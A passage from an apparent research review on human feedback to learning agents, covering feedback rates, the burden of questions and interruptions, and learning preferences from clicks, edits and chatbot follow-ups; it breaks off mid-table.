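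People seem to keep giving feedback when they can see what it is for. But the uncertainty chart shows how this can go wrong. Its bars shrank whenever the agent got feedback in a similar situation, whether or not the feedback was any good, and Li and colleagues suspect that people gave feedback to shrink the bars. The agents that received the most feedback cleared the fewest rows, though the differences in final performance weren't statistically significant.

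The museum study gives another reason to doubt that people simply stop giving feedback when the agent is good enough. The agents' scores rose quickly and then dropped partway through, because trainers who had taught Mario to run to the right moved on to harder things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Feedback fell even though the trainers had found more to teach. Li and colleagues suggest that people tire of pressing buttons, which is plausible at one press every two seconds, but they didn't measure tiredness.

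### When the trainer is busy

TAMER trainers had nothing else to do, so a competing task can't explain why they gave less feedback over time. But a competing task may explain why people give little feedback in the first place. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 71 people played Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each player controlled a spaceship with one hand on the arrow keys, and could press "up" or "down" to tell the robot it had done a good or bad job. Candon told AIhub that people gave little feedback because they were focused on playing.

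Players' feedback did not clearly decline over six games of about a minute and a half each. However, ten minutes is a short time, and the robot reminded everyone to give feedback during the third and fourth games. Players averaged eight feedback presses a minute, but rates ranged from 0 to 160, and half the players gave about four or fewer. Of all the feedback, 83.5% was positive, which suggests that satisfied players did not go quiet. If they had, most of the remaining feedback should have been complaints.

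The experiment mainly tested those reminders. In the third and fourth games, the robot began crossing to the player's side of the screen to help. Half of the players heard the reminder before it first crossed, and half heard it afterwards. The robot also spoke either for itself ("so I am a better player") or for the team ("so we are a better team").

Reminders briefly increased feedback. Players who heard the early reminder pressed a key 3.2 seconds later on average, while those who hadn't yet had a reminder took 12.2 seconds from the same point. In the ten seconds after the reminder, the first group pressed 3.7 times and the second 1.1 times. The late reminder was followed by only 2.0 presses in ten seconds. Candon and colleagues think the early reminder drew players' attention to something new that they could judge, whereas there was nothing new to see after the late one.

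Neither reminder significantly changed the amount of feedback over a whole game, and the second reminder drew 28% fewer presses than the first. Candon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reminders become less effective with repetition. Alternatively, people may have had less to comment on because the robot's help was no longer new by the fourth game.

The wording had no significant effect on how much feedback people gave, but with "we" they agreed more strongly that their feedback had been helpful (5.72 against 4.87 out of 7) and found the robot less annoying (1.82 against 2.40). Both annoyance scores are low, so one reminder per game evidently didn't bother people much. The difference may have little to do with the reminders, because the robot used "I" or "we" in everything it said. Every player also got two reminders, so the study can't show whether a robot that gave none would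 have been even less annoying.

### Feedback from people who never signed up to teach

The trainers in all of these experiments had agreed to train something. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent that learned from people who were simply spending time online. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. It acted without being asked, for example by proposing a topic of conversation, and members could type commands to reward or punish it.

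In five months, Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about 12 per person, or 21 a day from the whole group. A visitor to the Amsterdam museum typically gave more feedback in half a minute than the average member of this group gave in five months. We can't tell from the total whether individual members slowed down over time, but it is probably a better guide than the museum to how much feedback an agent can expect from people who have their own reasons for being where it is.

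### Answering phone prompts for weeks

The closest evidence on weeks of repeated questions comes from experience sampling (also called ecological momentary assessment), in which psychologists use phones to prompt people several times a day to report their mood or what they are doing. These prompts interrupt people much as a system's questions about their preferences would, and researchers routinely record compliance, the share of prompts that people answer.

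Compliance is surprisingly high, averaging around 79% with large differences between studies, according to *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, an article from m-Path, a platform for such studies. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* summarises the broadest analysis, Wrzus and Neubauer's *Ecological momentary assessment* (2022), which combined 477 articles. A typical study sent six prompts a day for a week. The number of prompts was unrelated to compliance, but paying people increased it.

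Other analyses did find lower compliance in studies that asked more. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* (Vachon, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2019) covered people with depression, bipolar disorder or psychosis, and found lower compliance in studies with more prompts per day. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) examined 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more prompts in total and in those that lasted more days. The finding about study length bears most directly on whether people respond less over time, although long studies may differ from short ones in other ways, such as who agrees to join them.

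Experiments can separate these influences better because they randomly assign people to schedules. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) ran two with German students in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*. One varied the number of prompts per day and the other the length of each questionnaire. Participants rated burden from 1 to 7. Hasselhorn and colleagues compare their results with those of Eisele and colleagues, who varied both number and length, and of Stone and colleagues, who studied people with chronic pain.

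| Experiment | What varied | Burden | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasselhorn and colleagues, 313 students, one week | 3 or 9 prompts a day | 2.01 with 3, 2.56 with 9 | 71% and 68%, not a significant difference |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues, 282 students, two weeks | 33 or 82 items per prompt | 2.40 and 2.51, not a significant difference | 75% and 72%, not a significant difference |
| Eisele and colleagues, students, two weeks | 3, 6 or 9 prompts a day | No effect | No effect |
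| The same experiment | 30 or 60 items per prompt | Higher with 60 | Lower with 60 |
| Stone and colleagues, people in pain, two weeks | 3, 6 or 12 prompts a day | Higher with more prompts | No effect |

More frequent prompts raised burden in one of the two student experiments, while longer questionnaires raised it in the other. Pay explains part of this apparent contradiction. Eisele and colleagues paid people 80 euros for nine prompts a day but only 40 for three, and the extra money may have made up for the extra interruptions. Hasselhorn and colleagues paid both groups the same. They also swapped the groups' schedules after a week, and people again reported more burden during the week with nine prompts.

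The effect of length in Eisele's experiment may have come partly from the content of the extra questions. Some were about stressful situations, which could have made people dwell on the bad parts of their day. Eisele's participants also had only 90 seconds to respond to each prompt, so anyone who was cooking or talking was likely to miss it. In Hasselhorn's experiment on length, participants had 45 minutes to respond and could wait for a better moment.

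Frequent prompts are therefore a more likely cause of burden than long questionnaires. The questionnaires in Hasselhorn's first experiment had around 30 items, so nine a day came to about 270 items. Three long questionnaires a day in the second experiment came to 246. Despite the similar workload, tripling the number of prompts raised burden by about half a point, while lengthening the questionnaires raised it by only a tenth of a point. However, one of the three questions in the burden scale was about annoyance at the number of prompts, which made the scale more sensitive to frequency than to length. Even with nine prompts a day, average burden was well below the middle of the scale.

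More frequent prompts didn't lower compliance in any of these experiments, and longer questionnaires did so only in Eisele's, so neither is an established cause of people giving up. But Hasselhorn's participants had to answer a minimum share of the prompts to get paid, and most were promised a personal report on their results. A person whose email assistant keeps asking about their preferences has neither incentive, so the same burden could lead them to stop answering.

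Compliance also depends on when a prompt arrives. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries received about 11.5 prompts a day for nine days and answered 63% of them. They were more likely to answer prompts that followed a period of sitting, walking or running than prompts sent at random times, and less likely to answer at weekends.

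People can also keep answering while putting in less effort. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes careless answers as a subtler form of disengagement than missed prompts. In one small study it cites, people who had answered prompts for many months said they coped by responding quickly and that their answers had become more neutral.

Hasselhorn's second experiment may show a trace of this. People with the long questionnaire skipped hardly any more prompts than people with the short one, but the moods they reported varied less from one prompt to the next. The mood questions came at or near the end, after dozens of others. Their reports of how sociably they had been behaving, which came near the start, showed a smaller drop in variation that wasn't statistically significant.

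## What makes a question costly to the person who answers it?

A question takes time to answer, and it can also break someone's concentration, make them think hard, or irritate them because it seems pointless. Some of these burdens have little to do with how many questions a person gets.

### Interruption

If the robot asks about olives while a cook is counting slices of pepperoni, the cook has to stop, answer, and then find their place again. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of this kind of interruption on 50 people working at a computer. Each person did 18 tasks averaging about half a minute, such as adding four-digit numbers or filling in a form. Twelve times, a window covered the work and presented a side task, either choosing a title for a news summary or deciding whether to trade a stock. Both groups did the same work, but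 the window appeared about halfway through a task for half of the people and just after they had finished one for the other half.

The table lists the tasks from hardest to easiest, as the participants ranked them. The times are for the group interrupted mid-task and exclude time spent on the side task. The annoyance scale runs from 1 (not annoying) to 25 (intolerable).

| Task | Seconds without interruption | Seconds with interruption | Annoyance, side task after the task | Annoyance, side task mid-task |
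|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 31.5 | 39.1 | 10.3 | 17.2 |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 | 49.3 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| Counting words | 15.3 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 | 38.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Selecting words | 16.2 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 | 32.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

An interruption added one to eight seconds to a task, an increase of 3% to 27%. People who got their side tasks between main tasks showed no such slowdown.

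The group with mid-task interruptions also made twice as many errors, about two in every ten tasks rather than one. They made about as many errors even on the tasks that weren't interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were saving some attention for the next interruption. If so, a system that might ask a question at any moment takes attention away from people's work even when it isn't asking anything.

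Average annoyance was 7.3 when the side task came after a main task and 11.4 when it interrupted one. (Bailey and Konstan report a 64% increase, but the increase between these averages is 56%.) Anxiety, measured on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, rose over the session by 11.7 points in the interrupted group and by 6.3 points in the group that got the side task afterward.

A question can still annoy people when it waits for a break in their work. People who had just finished adding were more annoyed by a side task than people in the middle of a form. One participant said that "the more difficult the task, the more I wanted a break" before doing anything else. A question that comes right after hard work may therefore annoy people more than one that interrupts easy work.

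People also finished the side tasks about 15% faster when these interrupted the main task, though the difference wasn't quite significant. Bailey and Konstan think people were eager to get back to the main task. Someone in the same hurry may answer a preference query carelessly, but the side tasks had no objectively right answers, so the experiment can't show whether haste made the answers worse.

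*The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (Bailey, Konstan and Carlis, 2001), the first report of the same experiment, addresses programs that interrupt people as soon as the programs need input. The side tasks in the experiment were unrelated to the main tasks, but a preference query usually is related, which could make it more or less disruptive. Bailey and Konstan mention earlier research by Gillie and Broadbent suggesting that interruptions do more harm when they resemble the task. If so, a robot's question about toppings would be more disruptive while the cook is counting toppings. On the other hand, a question about the pizza keeps the cook's attention on the pizza. The participants also had to deal with each window immediately, whereas a chatbot's question can often stay on the screen until the user is ready.

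A system can interrupt between the steps of a task instead of waiting for the whole task to end. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks that most people agreed on, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, or between writing a summary and saving it. The worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing a correction or watching a video.

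Another 16 people then did editing, summarising and web-search tasks, during which a news item sometimes filled the screen. Interruptions at the predicted best moments were 56% less annoying than those at the worst moments and 43% less than those at random moments. People also reported less frustration and time pressure, and felt that the program had more respect for their work.

The comparison with random moments is the more useful one, because a program that has no information about what its user is doing will effectively interrupt at random. But to time the interruptions well, an experimenter watched each participant's screen and triggered them by hand, while a real assistant would have to detect the pauses itself.

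### Effort

Well-timed questions still take work to answer, and some kinds take much more than others. In Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, 18 people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink, by taking hold of its arm and moving it. After two demonstrations of each skill, they invited Simon to ask questions. Cakmak and Thomaz had scripted these in advance, with a different type for each skill:

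- **Label questions.** Simon poured the cereal in a new way and asked whether that was all right.
- **Feature questions.** Simon asked whether some aspect of the skill mattered, such as the height from which it poured the drink.
- **Demonstration questions.** Simon moved its arm to a new position and asked the teacher to show it how to add salt from there.

| Question type | Seconds for Simon to ask | Seconds for the person to answer | Total |
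|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.11 | 3.31 | 17.42 |
| Feature | 9.56 | 7.17 | 16.73 |
| Demonstration | 7.36 | 24.07 | 31.43 |

People answer label questions by far the fastest, but they have to watch Simon pour the cereal before judging it. When that time is included, feature questions take slightly less time than label questions. Most of the extra answer time for feature questions came from a few non-native English speakers who didn't understand what Simon was asking, so the experimenter had to repeat it. Without these cases, the average answer to a feature question took 4.07 seconds. The delay probably had more to do with how Simon phrased its questions than with asking about features.

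The time a question takes is also an imperfect guide to how hard it feels. Demonstrations took about seven times as long as labels, yet participants' ease rankings of the three question types didn't differ significantly. Ten of the 18 participants found label questions easiest, while seven ranked feature questions last and seven ranked demonstrations last. One participant said that the feature question "actually made me think".

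Quick answers can also leave out things the robot needs to know. Nearly everyone answered the label questions with a plain yes or no, but one person who had said yes explained in the survey that this would only work with a full box of cereal. Another couldn't answer a feature question with yes or no because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should learn to understand replies like "sometimes". People could then answer honestly more easily, although the robot would have more difficulty processing their replies.

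Cakmak and Thomaz also studied the questions people ask as learners. Twelve people watched videos of simple tasks and then questioned the experimenter, who required at least three questions per task. They averaged about 41 questions in 25 minutes, or one every 37 seconds, which is more often than Simon asked in its "constant" mode. About 82% of the questions were about features, and 81% could be answered yes or no. In 62% of them, the learner used the objects or a gesture, for example by holding a block straight and asking whether they could lower it without tilting it. People evidently ask many questions when they are learning, but they make them easy to answer.

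A larger experiment compared mental load directly. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, recruited 144 people online. Half of them taught a program to land a simulated spacecraft, and half taught one to caption photographs. Everyone gave feedback in four ways:

- They demonstrated the answer, by flying the lander with four keys or typing a one-word caption.
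- They gave an attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
- They chose the better of two landings or captions.
- They marked the best part, by selecting a stretch of the flight or the area of the photograph that justified the caption.

In both tasks, marking the best part took longest, and people rated it the most demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use. Someone marking the best part has to work out which piece of the attempt deserves the credit, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down requires only an overall verdict.

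In the landing task, choosing between two options took people longer than giving demonstrations or thumbs, and they were less confident in their answers, probably because they had two videos to watch. This is evidence against the common assumption among researchers that comparisons, which much preference learning relies on, are easy for people. Participants didn't dislike comparisons, though, and ranked them second among the four methods in both tasks.

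Demonstrations were among the easiest methods, which seems to contradict the result with Simon. The controls probably explain the difference, since moving a robot's arm through a salting motion is much more work than pressing four keys or typing "library". Koppol and colleagues had expected burden to grow with the number of possible responses, and demonstrations have by far the most. But a person captioning a photograph types the word that comes to mind, without running through every word they know.

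The study's second measure of mental load did not match the ratings. While giving feedback, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower reactions were meant to indicate a heavier load. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest while marking the best part, the method they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on those questions and so had more chances to attend to the circle. The ratings are more convincing here, since they fit the response times and the complaints of frustration. But each person answered only five questions of each type, so the experiment can't show which type would be most tiring after a hundred.

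### Order

The same questions can be easier or harder to answer depending on their order. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) had 26 people teach a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and compared three ways for it to choose its next question. In standard active learning, the robot asked about whatever it was most uncertain of. The second method tried to minimise the teacher's workload by making the questions follow on from one another. The third, a hybrid of the two, was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing.

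Racca and colleagues argue that standard active learning, which is meant to make training efficient, can undermine it by slowing teachers down or leading them into mistakes. In the dissertation *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning*, Racca (2020) reports that the choice of strategy affected people's error rates, response times and workload.

Part of the problem is that an answer usually reduces the robot's uncertainty about related questions too. Suppose a cook says that mushrooms go under the cheese, and the robot now puts the chance that peppers do too at 75%. Asking about peppers would then yield 0.81 bits, while asking whether the cook likes to wash up along the way, which the robot puts at 50%, would yield a full bit. A robot that always picks the most informative question will ask about washing up next, and perhaps oven temperature after that, so the cook has to change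 subject every time.

The calculation assumes that the cook answers both questions perfectly. If the sudden change of subject makes the cook answer wrongly one time in ten, the question about washing up is worth only 0.53 bits, and the robot should have asked about peppers. (The error rate is invented for the example, but a fairly small one is enough to reverse the order.)

Questions that a robot picks because it is uncertain can also be hard to answer for other reasons. The robot may keep asking when to add the olives because the cook hardly cares, and someone with no clear preference may well hesitate.

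The robot may also need to know about unusual cases that people haven't demonstrated because the movements are awkward. One of Simon's label questions showed a valid way of pouring cereal that no teacher had demonstrated, and Cakmak and Thomaz think this was because the arm was difficult to move into that position. If Simon had asked for a demonstration there, the teacher would have had to make the movement people found hardest. Simon performed the movement itself, so the teacher only had to say yes. The most informative question therefore isn't always the hardest to answer, and a robot can sometimes do the difficult part itself.

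### Questions without a visible purpose

People are also less willing to answer when they can't see what good it does. Rashid and colleagues (2006) found that people rated more films when they were shown what their ratings were worth to others. Rating a film took no less effort than before, so effort alone can't have held them back.

This fits the behaviour of Simon's teachers, who skipped most of the questions Simon already had the answer to, and of the Tetris trainers, who kept training longer when a chart showed them their agent's performance. Film ratings differ from most preference queries, though, because they help strangers find something to watch. When an email assistant asks whether its user prefers short replies, only the user benefits. The assistant could explain that the answer will save the user from editing future drafts, but this might not motivate people the way helping others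 does. The explanation would also have to be true, since users will notice if their answers don't change the drafts.

### Automatic answers

When a prompt appears often and the same response always dismisses it, people can learn to give that response without reading. Permission prompts are especially likely to have this effect because "yes" lets the user continue, while "no" may stop them or lead to more questions. If "yes" has caused no trouble the last fifty times, reading the next prompt seems like a waste of effort.

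Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that constant questions annoy users and lead them to accept default settings automatically. In their example, someone in a hurry asks an assistant about the weather, and the weather app requests access to their contacts so that it can recommend itself to those people. The user says yes, although they would rather not share their contacts.

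Serramia and colleagues didn't test this claim themselves, but they cite studies of privacy notices. Kretschmer and colleagues found that people ignored cookie banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that most people signing up for a social network skipped its privacy policy.

These studies concern permission rather than preference, so they only indirectly support the idea that people answer repeated preference queries automatically. Ignoring a banner is also different from agreeing to it. The studies don't isolate the effect of repetition either. To do that, researchers would have to compare how people respond to their first banner and their hundredth. Many banners highlight the "accept" button and hide the one for declining, so people might click "accept" even the first time.

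The same caution applies to coding agents that ask for approval before they run commands. These prompts encourage users to approve without reading, since work stops until they agree. But a high approval rate wouldn't prove that users had stopped reading, because most of the commands may be reasonable.

A question like "Do you prefer short or long replies?" doesn't stop people from continuing their task, and neither answer is the obvious way to dismiss it. People who have stopped reading might still always pick the option on the left, or close the window. The risk of a thoughtless answer is greater when a preference question looks like a permission prompt, such as "I've used your usual tone. Is that OK?", because "yes" is the obvious way to dismiss it.

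An assistant would learn little from such a question if the user often answered automatically. Suppose that a user approves without reading 80% of the time and answers honestly otherwise, and that the assistant starts with even odds on whether the user likes the tone. A user who likes it will always say yes, but one who doesn't will also say yes 80% of the time. A "yes" should therefore raise the assistant's estimate only from 50% to 56%, while a "no" should lower it to 0%. On average, the answer provides 0.11 bits of information, about a ninth of what an attentive user's answer would provide. An assistant that assumes its user reads everything will treat the first "yes" as conclusive.

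### Number and design

Some burdens grow with every question, because each one takes time to ask and answer and may interrupt the person. The students in the experiment by Hasselhorn and colleagues, for example, reported more burden when their phones prompted them more often. Frequent questions can also make people feel less in control, as Cakmak and colleagues found with Simon. Repetition presumably also leads people to answer automatically, though this habit forms more easily when a prompt always accepts the same click.

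The burden of each question depends on its design. With Simon, five requests for a demonstration took as long as nine label questions, including the time spent asking. Replacing many easy questions with a few hard ones may save people very little time. Timing also matters. Bailey and Konstan's participants all got twelve side tasks, but they slowed down only when these arrived mid-task. Mental effort depends mainly on the type and order of the questions, and people can be willing to answer more when they see the purpose.

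The burden of expecting an interruption may depend more on whether a question could come at any moment than on how many do, since it appeared even in tasks that nothing interrupted. Bailey and Konstan didn't vary the frequency of interruptions, so a system that asks rarely but unpredictably might impose much of the same burden.

Some robot designers already measure the burden of questions by more than their number. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) worked on a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot may need help with an unfamiliar food. Their software predicts the workload of a request from its type and the timing of requests, and takes that prediction into account when deciding whether to ask. The predictions are based on data from a study that included 14 people with mobility limitations.

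## What can an agent learn from clicks, edits and follow-up messages?

A system can learn what people prefer without interrupting them with questions by observing what they already do on a screen. People click on one search result and skip another, rewrite a draft before sending it, or tell a chatbot to try again. These actions take no extra effort, but each can have several explanations, and a system that picks the wrong one learns the wrong preference.

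### Clicks and reading time

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tested whether a click on a search result can be treated as a vote for the page. They tracked students' eyes while the students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The first experiment had 34 students and the second had 22 more. In the second, some students saw Google's results with the top two swapped or the whole page in reverse order, and none of them suspected anything. Separately, judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

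Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google's first result is usually better, which explains only part of the difference. Across pages in the normal order and pages with the top two results swapped, judges preferred the second result in 24 cases where the student clicked on only one of the two. The student clicked on the first in 15 of those cases. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias because they think people trust the search engine to put the best result on top.

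Clicks also depend on the other options on the page, as with the empty sauce jar. When the results were in reverse order, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant, presumably because they were choosing the best of what they had seen. A click therefore means that the person thought a result looked better than the ones they skipped, not that it was good.

Eye tracking showed that students mostly read search results from top to bottom and looked at little below the one they clicked. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. Joachims and colleagues therefore treated a clicked result as better than any unclicked result above it. If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, this rule ranks 3 above 2, and 5 above both 2 and 4. It doesn't rank result 1, which had nothing above it, or results 6 and 7, which the person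 may never have seen.

In the first experiment, the rule's conclusions matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so the rule came fairly close to what explicit feedback could have achieved. It did just as well when the results were in reverse order. When judges looked at the pages themselves instead of the summaries, its conclusions matched their preferences 78% of the time.

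Another rule, that a clicked result is more relevant than the unclicked one just below it, seemed even more accurate in the first experiment, at 84%. But someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would score 62% on this rule, because Google's order is usually right. The rule is also of little use for improving a search engine, since it can only confirm the existing order.

People also give feedback when they don't click. About 40% of the searches in the second experiment led to no clicks. Someone might search for "oed", ignore the results, then search for "oxford english dictionary" and click on one. Joachims and colleagues inferred that the clicked result was better than the top result of the first search, and the people who judged the pages agreed 85% of the time. Rephrasing a search was therefore about as good a signal as skipping a result.

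Reading time, or dwell time, is harder to interpret. Joachims and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them. But Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that when people were searching for information, reading time didn't indicate whether a document was relevant, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A searcher may leave quickly because the answer was in the first line, or stay for ten minutes because they can't find it. Fox and colleagues (2005) predicted relevance well by combining reading time with other behaviour, such as how the person left the page. Even if an agent can predict what holds someone's attention, that may not be what they would choose on reflection.

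### Confidence weighting

A search engine has a record of the results it showed, but a television recommender may have only a record of what people watched. That record doesn't reveal whether they disliked the other programmes or had never heard of them. Hu, Koren and Volinsky's *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) addresses this by separating the system's estimate of what a viewer likes from its confidence in that estimate.

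They let r stand for how many times a viewer has watched a programme in full, so that r = 0.7 means the viewer saw 70% of it once. The preference, p, is 1 if the viewer watched any of it and 0 otherwise. The confidence, c, grows with the amount of viewing:

c = 1 + α × r

The constant α controls how fast confidence grows, and Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40.

| Viewing history | r | p | c |
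|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gave up after a tenth | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Watched 70% | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

The model describes each viewer and each programme with a list of numbers, and combines the two lists to predict p. Training adjusts the numbers to make the sum of c × (p − prediction)² as small as possible, with an extra penalty for large numbers so that the model doesn't memorise the data. If the model predicts 0.5 for everything in the table, the programme the viewer never watched adds 0.25 to the sum, and the one they watched twice adds 20.25. The model therefore needs much stronger evidence to predict that someone dislikes a programme they have watched twice than to predict that they would like one they haven't seen.

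The model has to include the programmes each viewer didn't watch, even at low confidence. Without them, every preference value p would be 1, and the model could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything.

Watching a programme repeatedly is stronger evidence that someone likes it than watching it once. A single viewing has many other explanations, such as a viewer who fell asleep or stayed on the channel after the previous programme, and these become less plausible with repetition. But as Hu and colleagues point out, watching something more doesn't mean liking it more. Someone may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

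The formula handles abandoned programmes badly. Someone who gives up after a tenth of a programme gets p = 1, which counts as mild evidence that they liked it. Hu and colleagues mention that designers can require a minimum amount of viewing before p becomes 1. That would help, although a viewer who quickly switched off because they disliked the programme would then look the same as one who never watched it.

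### Learning from edits

A click only selects from what is already there, while an edit shows what the person wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a way for a writing assistant to learn from the changes people make to its drafts. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. The algorithm leaves the language model itself unchanged and builds up a collection of written notes about the user:

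1. A request arrives, such as notes for an email. The assistant looks up the most similar past requests, for example the closest five.
2. Each past request has a note attached, such as "informal, no closing". The language model merges these notes into one description of what the user probably wants this time.
3. The assistant adds the description to its instructions and writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft. The software counts how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they inserted, deleted or replaced. This count is the cost that the assistant tries to reduce.
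5. If the user changed very little, the assistant saves the description it used. Otherwise it asks the language model which preference would best explain the difference between the draft and the edited text, and saves that.

The assistant skips the explanation in step 5 when the user has hardly changed anything, because the language model, given two nearly identical texts, would wrongly output that the user has no preferences.

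Step 1 matters because preferences depend on the situation. Most people write differently to a friend than to their boss. In the experiments, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences varied with the type of document, and the assistant didn't know the type. For example, the simulated user wanted encyclopedia articles summarised in bullet points and research abstracts summarised in the style of a tweet with emojis.

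| Total tokens edited over 200 requests | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But an assistant that learned a single preference and applied it to every summary caused 35% more editing than one that learned nothing. CIPHER's descriptions of what users preferred were often vague or wrong. Of the five possible preferences for summaries, the description it used was closest to the correct one only about half the time.

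Learning from edits was in some ways easier with a simulated user than it would be with real people. Gao and colleagues assumed that every edit reflected a preference, but real people also correct mistakes. If someone changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because the meeting is on Thursday, the assistant shouldn't conclude anything about their style. Real users in a hurry may also send a draft they don't much like, and the algorithm would count that as a success.

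The study included a test with three people, who edited summaries from CIPHER and from the assistant that knew the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. However, Gao and colleagues told the participants which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can learn people's own preferences.

One advantage of written notes is that the user can read and correct them. If the assistant writes down "prefers emojis" after one cheerful email, the user can delete the line.

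### Finding feedback in conversations

People who dislike a chatbot's answer often write back instead of editing it. Researchers treat these messages as implicit feedback, even when they are blunt, because the user mainly wants a better answer.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts follow-up messages using categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. A user may rephrase the request, point out that the answer is wrong, explain how to fix it, ask for something that was missing ("Could you label y-axis in this plot?"), or praise the answer. Anything else, such as a new question, doesn't count as feedback. The conversations came from two public collections, LMSYS, which has chats from a website where people compare language models, and WildChat, which has chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

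How much feedback these chats contain depends heavily on what researchers count:

| Study and labelling method | What counted as feedback | Share in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | Any of the categories above | 30 of 34 second messages, and 85 of 86 from the fifth message on |
| Jin and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Another attempt at the same request, or praise | 33% of all user messages, or 45% without the opening ones |
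| Shi and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | About 13% of conversations with more than one turn |

The second study is *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the third is *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). All three used the same collection, so the differences come mainly from their definitions and methods. A user's request that a chatbot add a label to a plot is negative feedback under Liu's categories, but the user may have been happy with the plot and moved on to the next step. Jin and colleagues also counted a request as new if the user had substantially reworded it, which Liu and colleagues would have called rephrasing. Liu's hand-labelled sample was also small.

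Across the studies, complaints and corrections greatly outnumber praise. In Jin's analysis, only 1.25% of user messages were positive, while 26.5% were new attempts that added some feedback. Such attempts made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Satisfied people tend to leave, so long conversations are more likely to be the difficult ones. The 83% figure therefore doesn't mean that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on.

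Software has trouble recognising these messages. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label every follow-up in their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback, but so did more than 60% of all the messages, so its flags were about as accurate as random ones. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and current models would probably do better. Shi and colleagues got better results from the larger GPT-4o, using 18 written criteria such as gratitude, factual error and insufficient detail. Its agreement with human labels was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed with one another about as well, which suggests that some messages are ambiguous to everyone.

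A user who writes "Okay, next question" may be satisfied or may have given up. *WildReward* (2026) uses real conversations to train reward models, and its grading instructions treat this message as neutral by default. But they also allow the grader to score it as positive if the chatbot's answer was good and strongly negative if it was poor. In those cases the score reflects the grader's opinion of the answer rather than anything in the user's message.

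*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from users' replies without needing to classify them. The model re-evaluates its answer with the user's reply in view, and training makes the parts that now seem like mistakes less likely. For example, a long introduction would look worse after the reply "shorter, please". A change of subject should barely affect the evaluation, and in the examples tested, unrelated replies did produce almost no change.

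### Does training on follow-ups help?

A complaint doesn't contain the answer the user wanted, so researchers usually have a language model write a new answer. They then train the chatbot either to imitate the new answer or to prefer it to the old one. Better scores after this training don't prove that the feedback helped, because a strong model would probably have written a better answer without seeing the complaint.

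Liu and colleagues separated the two effects. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, with or without the complaint in view. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of answers. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
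|---|---|---|---|---|
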